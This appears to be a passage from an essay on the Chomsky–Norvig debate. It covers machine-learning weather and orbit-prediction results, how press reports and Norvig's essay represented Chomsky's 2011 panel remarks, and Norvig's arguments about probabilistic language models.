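Microsoft's ObsCast, built by Zhao and colleagues, learns from satellites, radar, weather stations and balloons, and uses no data from physics-based models in training or forecasting. Over the United States and Europe, its forecasts of conditions near the ground were more accurate than those of the physics-based models in use, up to 18 hours ahead. Its lead shrank as forecasts reached further ahead, and at American weather stations one physics-based model predicted temperature slightly better after 14 hours.

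ObsCast is probably the nearest thing yet to Chomsky's film of the view from his window, but it covers only one region and less than a day. Zhao and colleagues say that other systems trained only on observations were still well behind the physics-based models. ECMWF is working on one of these observation-only systems, and *From observations to forecasts* (2026), from ECMWF, describes a prototype that can produce forecasts within minutes of receiving new observations.

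It is also unclear how far machine learning has overtaken physics-based forecasting. In July 2025 ECMWF added an AIFS ensemble, a set of slightly varied forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. ECMWF again reported gains of up to 20%, but called the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles and found the physics-based one substantially better at every forecast length it tested, although statistically correcting both made the difference much smaller. For forecasts two to six weeks ahead, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that an experimental machine-learning model matches the physics-based ensemble and has much smaller systematic errors.

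Chomsky was right that statistics could predict the weather better than people who understand it, at least on many measures. He could also argue that a good forecast from an AI weather model such as AIFS does not explain why a storm formed, and that most of these models learned from data that physics-based models had helped produce.

But meteorologists did care. They built these systems themselves and put them into use, and Rabier said that the AIFS would "transform weather science and predictions". Scientists evidently do treat better prediction as success when prediction is the aim, even if the model offers no new principle. Chomsky could call this engineering, since he told Katz that statistical methods might have practical uses. That seems fair for a weather service, but if any predictive success can be reclassified as engineering, nothing would count against his claim.

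### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

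Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained network a small number of correct forces and trained it further to predict the rest. It did badly. They then repeated this with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the network's answers. They got a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one of them the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance did not matter at all. When they did the same with a model that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

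This result supports Chomsky better than the weather example does, because the network predicted orbits very well but had apparently not learned the principle behind them. The data were also much cleaner than a film of leaves. The researchers generated the orbits from Newton's laws and left out the planets' pull on each other, so there was only one cause to find.

However, some of the failure came from how they set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned only a rough map of space, which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some added noise to keep small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions the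 network could use.

Newton's laws need only two. If a planet is at position x(t) and was at x(t − Δt) a short time earlier, its next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where the acceleration a(t) depends only on where the planet is now relative to the sun. The two positions show how fast it is moving, and gravity supplies the change.

When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could now read the dimensions of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998. In effect, the short-memory network had learned Newton's approach and the long-memory one had learned Kepler's. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less.

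Each side can use this result. A researcher who chose between the networks by accuracy alone would pick the one without Newton's force, which is Chomsky's point about the bees. But an ordinary transformer did learn to represent the force from data once it had to rely on the recent past. The researchers knew in advance that two positions were enough and that they should look for force, so this is closer to the combination of statistics and known structure that Chomsky recommended for language. They also admit that the network does not produce Newton's equation. They looked for the force inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network handled a new task, so the Newtonian network might still fail the earlier test.

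## How the remarks were reported and how Peter Norvig replied

Few people outside the room knew exactly what Chomsky had said, and the public argument started from one paragraph in a magazine. At the end of May 2011, Liberman wrote on Language Log that he was still hoping for a recording or a transcript.

### The press reports

Stephen Cass reported on the panel for Technology Review in *Unthinking Machines*, published the next day, 4 May. A MetaFilter discussion thread, *Simulated Language* (2011), reproduces his paragraph about the two linguists. Cass wrote that Chomsky "derided researchers in machine learning" who use purely statistical methods to mimic something in the world without trying to understand what it means. Chomsky supposedly compared them to scientists who could simulate the dance of a bee returning to the hive but did not ask why the bee behaved that way.

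Cass correctly reported that Chomsky objected to statistical success without understanding, but most of the details differ from InfiniteMIT's transcript. Chomsky attributed the new notion of success to "computational cognitive science", not machine learning. Many people in machine learning only want a product that works and have no theory of the mind to defend. Cass may have taken the term "machine learning" from Pinker, who had used it in his question.

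Chomsky did not mention a bee's dance either; he talked about filming swarms. The scientist in Cass's version copies a dance without asking what it means, and so misses something obvious. Chomsky's imaginary statistician was a more serious rival to the bee scientists, because the statistician predicted the swarm better than they could. Cass left out that concession, and in his paragraphs on the linguists he also left out the successes Chomsky granted and the example of word segmentation. He slightly misquoted Chomsky at the end, writing "very novel" where Chomsky said "I think novel".

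Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence* gave Chomsky only one sentence but came closer to what he said. It quoted the phrase about approximating unanalyzed data (with a spelling mistake) and explained that he meant methods that ignore the underlying structure of language. It did not mention the successes he had mentioned either.

Other sites shortened Cass's version further. The Kurzweil Library's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) kept the sentence with "derided" but left out the bee example. Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* said Chomsky advised AI researchers to understand human thought and not just mimic it, which left out his criticism of statistical methods. One MetaFilter user, relying only on Cass's paragraphs and Norvig's reply, thought Chomsky was attacking "experimental science as such", although Chomsky had presented the bee scientists' experiments as the right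 way to work.

### What Norvig quoted

Norvig had put his essay online by 27 May, when somebody linked to it on the forum Hacker News. The first version quoted Cass's paragraph, including the part about the dance. Partee told Liberman she was "pretty sure" Norvig had been at the panel, because she thought she remembered a striking-looking man whom she later saw speak in bright Hawaiian-style shirts. If she was right, he had heard Chomsky's whole answer but relied on somebody else's summary of it.

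When the transcript came out, Norvig replaced the paragraph with Chomsky's own words but kept Cass's "derided" sentence as an introduction. His quotation goes from "some successes, but a lot of failures" straight to "There is a notion of success", omitting more than 400 words without marking the cut. He did use an ellipsis a few words later, where he removed the reference to computational cognitive science.

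Norvig's quotation leaves out Chomsky's whole claim about method, including the word segmentation example, and the sentence that limits his criticism to work done "without any concern" for the structure of language. As a result, Chomsky seems to be saying that all statistical work on language succeeds only in the odd sense he describes. There is no reason to think Norvig meant to mislead anyone. He quotes the remaining words accurately, but the cut changes what they refer to.

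Later texts repeated the short version of the remarks. *Towards mapping contemporary AI* (Suhara, 2015), a set of slides for an MIT course, used it with the same unmarked omission. When Norvig reprinted the essay in a German book, *Berechenbarkeit der Welt?*, the abstract still opened with Cass's wording.

Norvig also revised his essay. He removed a sentence saying that it "speculates on what he might have meant". He has also taken out the claim, still present in a printout from early 2019, that Chomsky was wrong to "push the needle so far towards theory over facts". Norvig once thought it "much more likely" that children learn language by something like statistical inference, and now says only that they could.

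### The five claims

Norvig attributes five claims to Chomsky and answers each briefly before arguing at length. None of the five is simply a report of what Chomsky said that evening.

| Claim Norvig attributes to Chomsky | Where it comes from | Norvig's short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science | Inferred; Chomsky's answer did not mention engineering | It is not the sole goal of science, but it is evidence that a model has got something right |
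| Modelling facts accurately is butterfly collecting, and principles are what matter | The panel for the contrast, other writings for the butterflies | Science needs facts and theories, and has mostly consisted of gathering facts |
| Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight | The 1957 book for "no particular insight" into some problems of syntax; the rest inferred | Nobody can read billions of parameters, but one can study where a model succeeds and fails |
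| Statistical models work in the wrong way, because people turn a meaning into a tree and then into words, without probabilities | Partly Chomsky's prepared talk, where hierarchy comes before word order; the rest inferred | Markov models cannot cover all of language, but neither can trees without probabilities |
| Statistical models have been proved unable to learn language, so language is innate | The prepared talk for the innateness; the proof is inferred | The proof is about a different task, and nobody knows whether the innate ability is specific to language |

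Liberman, who had studied under Chomsky, thought that Norvig's extrapolation from Cass's short quotation was "mostly accurate" as an account of Chomsky's views. That is probably fair for Chomsky's career as a whole. But Norvig's list omits a major claim Chomsky made on the panel, that statistics succeeds when researchers combine it with properties of language, and Norvig never answers it.

Norvig also complains that Chomsky dismisses all probabilistic models because of the failings of one 50-year-old model. At the panel, Chomsky gave "sophisticated statistical analysis" as an example of work he disliked, and he named Bayesian methods, so he was not thinking only of Markov models.

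Norvig's answer about engineering has the most evidence behind it. He lists applications in which statistical models dominate, and says he switched to them after about 14 years of trying to make logical rules work. He saw many colleagues make the same change and none switch from statistical models to rules. This is good evidence about which tools work, but Chomsky had already conceded that statistical models can predict well.

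The proof cited in the fifth claim is a theorem that E. M. Gold published in 1967. Norvig explains it as a game in which one player picks a language from an infinite set and reads out sentences from it, and the other must eventually judge new sentences without a mistake. If the set contains the languages that context-free grammars generate, no strategy guarantees this by any fixed date. J. J. Horning showed two years later that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free languages to within an arbitrarily small error. Norvig is right that children do not have to win Gold's game. But Horning did not show that children hear enough speech to do what his learner does, and Chomsky's argument from the eagles does not depend on Gold's theorem.

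### "Never, ever, ever"

Norvig's main technical argument is that Chomsky's old objections apply to Markov models, not to probabilistic models in general. English speakers say "I never, ever fiddle" but "She never, ever fiddles", however often they repeat "ever". If a Markov model predicts each word from only the previous two, then after three "evers" it gives "fiddles" the same probability whether the sentence began with "I" or "She", because the subject is no longer among those two words. A model that uses the previous ten words has the same problem after eleven "evers".

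A simple fix is to give the machine one state for "the subject was I" and another for "the subject was she". The machine stays in whichever state it enters through any number of "evers" and then produces the matching verb. Attaching probabilities to its steps makes it a probabilistic model, and it still never makes the mistake.

This is an easier problem than Chomsky's nested pairs of 1957, which no machine with a fixed number of states can handle. Norvig's answer to harder cases like these is the probabilistic context-free grammar, which assigns a probability to each rule for building phrases. Suppose one sentence in ten has the form "if" + sentence + "then" + sentence. Each of the smaller sentences also has a one-in-ten chance of taking that form. Each extra level of nesting makes the whole sentence less probable but never impossible. Every "if" has a matching "then" because one rule supplies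 both words.

Norvig adds that any model without probabilities is a special case of a probabilistic one, with every probability set to 0 or 1. So a valid objection could only be that probabilistic models are too flexible, not too weak. This is correct, and it refutes the idea that probability itself is the problem. But too much flexibility is a serious fault in a theory of human language, and Chomsky later alleged more or less this fault when he said that language models learn impossible languages.

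Both of Norvig's repairs solve the problem by adding structure, the first with two states and the second with phrases. The probabilities are harmless but don't contribute to the solution. Norvig is recommending statistics combined with the structure of language, as Chomsky did in the words that Norvig cut.

### New sentences and colorless green ideas

Norvig reads Chomsky's 1969 remark about the "probability of a sentence" as an argument that every new sentence must have a probability of zero, though people produce new sentences all the time. He replies that this can be avoided by smoothing, which gives unseen word sequences a probability above zero. The simplest kind, Laplace smoothing, adds 1 to every count. In the earlier example, "dog" follows "the" 20 times out of 1,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the probability of "dog" becomes 21/101,000, or about 0.0002, and a word that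 never followed "the" gets 1/101,000, or about 0.00001. The method is crude because "dog" loses 99% of its probability, mostly to words that never follow "the". Better kinds of smoothing take away much less.

This does remove the zeros. It does not touch Chomsky's comparison with Japanese sentences, but Quine had already answered that.

Norvig's best argument concerns "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Chomsky thought a statistical model could not distinguish from the same words in reverse order. In 2001 Fernando Pereira, later Norvig's colleague at Google, tested this with a model trained on newspaper text. Norvig reports that the model gave the sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed version.

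Pereira's model grouped words into categories. Even if "colorless" never comes before "green" in the newspapers, words like "colorless" often come before words like "green", and the model can use that pattern. It learned these hidden categories by expectation maximisation, a procedure that starts with a guess, works out how well each word fits each category, improves the guess and repeats.

Norvig worried that Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, so he ran a much cruder model, with Laplace's smoothing and no categories, on books printed between 1800 and 1954. The sentence still came out about 10,000 times more probable. He also found that every pair of neighbouring words in it had already occurred in print, so if a part can be two words long, Chomsky was wrong about the "parts".

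These results refute Chomsky's 1957 argument as he stated it, but they do not show that a grammatical sentence is the same thing as a probable one. Both tests compare the same five words in two orders, which is the easiest comparison to get right. If a model gives each word in ordinary English a probability of about 1/100, a five-word sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a twenty-word sentence 10⁻⁴⁰. A scrambled string 200,000 times less probable than the five-word sentence still has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, far higher than that of the grammatical twenty-word sentence.

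Even when corrected for length and rare words, probability depends on things other than grammar. Norvig's own example is that people call an important football match "the big game" and not "the large game". English speakers know this, but "the large game" breaks no rule of syntax.

Norvig would reply that grammaticality is a matter of degree. Speakers disagree about some phrases and change their minds. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb without an object, yet somebody wrote "It quaked her bowels". Norvig thinks a theory that classes every sentence as either grammatical or ungrammatical must reject this one as a mistake or accept it along with many bad sentences. A probabilistic model can simply assign it a low probability. This is a real difficulty for the two-way classification, but printing errors are rare too, and a low probability alone is not enough to distinguish them from unusual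 usage.

### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig took his title from a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman described a "data modeling" culture, to which he thought 98% of statisticians belonged. Its members assume that nature works by some fairly simple process, such as a straight-line relation plus noise, and use data to estimate the numbers in it. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture use complicated methods, such as large collections of decision trees, to predict an output from an input, and do not expect the fitted function to resemble anything in nature.

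Breiman defended the small second culture. He argued that if the simple model is wrong, the statistician's conclusions describe the model rather than the world. Several models may also fit the data about equally well, and then nobody can say which describes the true process. Norvig remembers an engineer on the Viking missions joking that his job was to land on the geologists' model of Mars, not on Mars itself.

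Norvig thinks Chomsky objects mainly to algorithmic modelling, which fits what Chomsky said on the panel. It also shows why neither man answers the other's argument. Breiman judged a model by how well it predicts new data, and Chomsky had already granted that the film of the bees would do that. Breiman adds a warning that applies to Chomsky's side, that an elegant explanation is worth little if the process it explains does not exist.

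Norvig concedes more about insight than his tone suggests, and two of his examples could support Chomsky's argument. In the first, he tests the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words and finds that it is right 75.3% of the time, while "I before E" alone is right 79.3% of the time. He says a table of letter sequences would be far more accurate but would offer no concise insight, which would require knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. In the second, he gives a formula and a table for the number of handshakes among up to nine Supreme Court justices. The two agree on every entry, but if Congress added a tenth justice, only the formula would give the answer, 10 × 9 / 2 = 45.

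Norvig describes Chomsky's attitude to data less fairly. He says that Chomsky puts the facts of language use "out of bounds", but in the 1965 sentence that Norvig quotes, Chomsky says that observed use "may provide evidence" and denies only that it is the subject matter of linguistics. Norvig cannot imagine Laplace saying the same about observations of the planets, but those observations are evidence about gravity, which is the subject being studied.

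Norvig is more convincing when he turns from speaking to listening. A speaker may know exactly what he wants to say, but a listener gets a noisy, ambiguous signal, such as a blurred word that could be "dog" or "fog", and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, started from this problem, and Norvig suspects that Chomsky would have changed his mind if he had started there too.

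The computational linguist Martin Kay had drawn a different lesson from ambiguity in a 2005 speech, which a reader sent to Liberman. Kay thought that the ambiguity left after a good linguistic analysis is mostly a question about the world, such as what would be reasonable to say in the situation. Statistics on neighbouring words stand in for the missing knowledge of the world, and he called the result an "ignorance model". He still thought statistical work was a great enterprise.

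### How people received the essay

Liberman recommended the essay and wrote in a later Language Log post that he mostly shared Norvig's reaction. He sees statistical methods as instruments for linguists, like the telescope and the microscope, and not as a rival to linguistics.

Even sympathetic readers disliked the ending, where Norvig compares Chomsky to the television presenter Bill O'Reilly. In January 2011, O'Reilly had said that nobody could explain the tides and offered this as an argument for God. Norvig argued that both men care about deep "why" questions and not about how things work. Dan H, a commenter on Liberman's post, replied that physicists do want to know why gravity works and have spent a century on it. Chomsky had also told the MIT audience that modern science began when Galileo let himself be puzzled by falling stones, whereas O'Reilly treated a puzzle as proof that science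 had reached its limit.

Norvig also called Chomsky a "Mystic", because Chomsky had written approvingly of Plato's idea that people remember knowledge from an earlier life. Another commenter, Leonardo Boiko, agreed with most of the essay but called this a personal attack. He pointed out that Chomsky cites Plato as a forerunner and believes that universal grammar comes from the physical brain. The passage Norvig quotes ends with "human biological endowment", which does not suggest mysticism. Boiko noticed that Norvig had since softened the wording to "perhaps a bit of a Mystic".

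Chomsky was partly responsible for this. Liberman remembered a 1965 lecture in which Chomsky called Plato's theory the only adequate account of human learning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked whether he was seriously proposing reincarnation, and Chomsky replied that it was a better hypothesis than anything psychologists had come up with since. Liberman thought Chomsky said this to shock people, not because he believed it.

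Others thought Norvig had missed the point. An early commenter on Hacker News found the one paragraph quoted from Chomsky clearer than the rest of Norvig's essay. *Butterfly collecting*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, described "quite a furore" and expressed surprise that anyone would disagree with Chomsky. According to the post, Chomsky was saying that Google Translate teaches us nothing about how people use language, though he had not mentioned Google Translate.

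By late June, the exchange was being reported as a contest. The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) summarises an article by Kevin Gold, an assistant professor at Rochester Institute of Technology. Gold repeated Cass's "derided" sentence almost word for word. He credited Norvig with showing that statistical reasoning can use much more than the previous word or two, but said people used the better methods less often in practice. He thought Norvig's basic position, like Breiman's, was that nature may have no simple model to find.

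The computer scientist Fei-Yue Wang (2011) replied to the panel as a whole in *A Question for AAAI*. Wang argued that the golden age of AI was only now arriving, with the web, and that the field urgently needed better data-driven methods, not a reboot.

Chomsky does not appear to have answered Norvig directly. He returned to the subject when interviewers raised it, as Katz did in 2012. In a later interview published by the University of Rochester, the linguist Jeffrey Runner asked him what big data could do for linguistics and quoted a book in which Chomsky had again criticised "computational cognitive science". Chomsky replied that the matter was more complicated than that, and again discussed Galileo and Newton.
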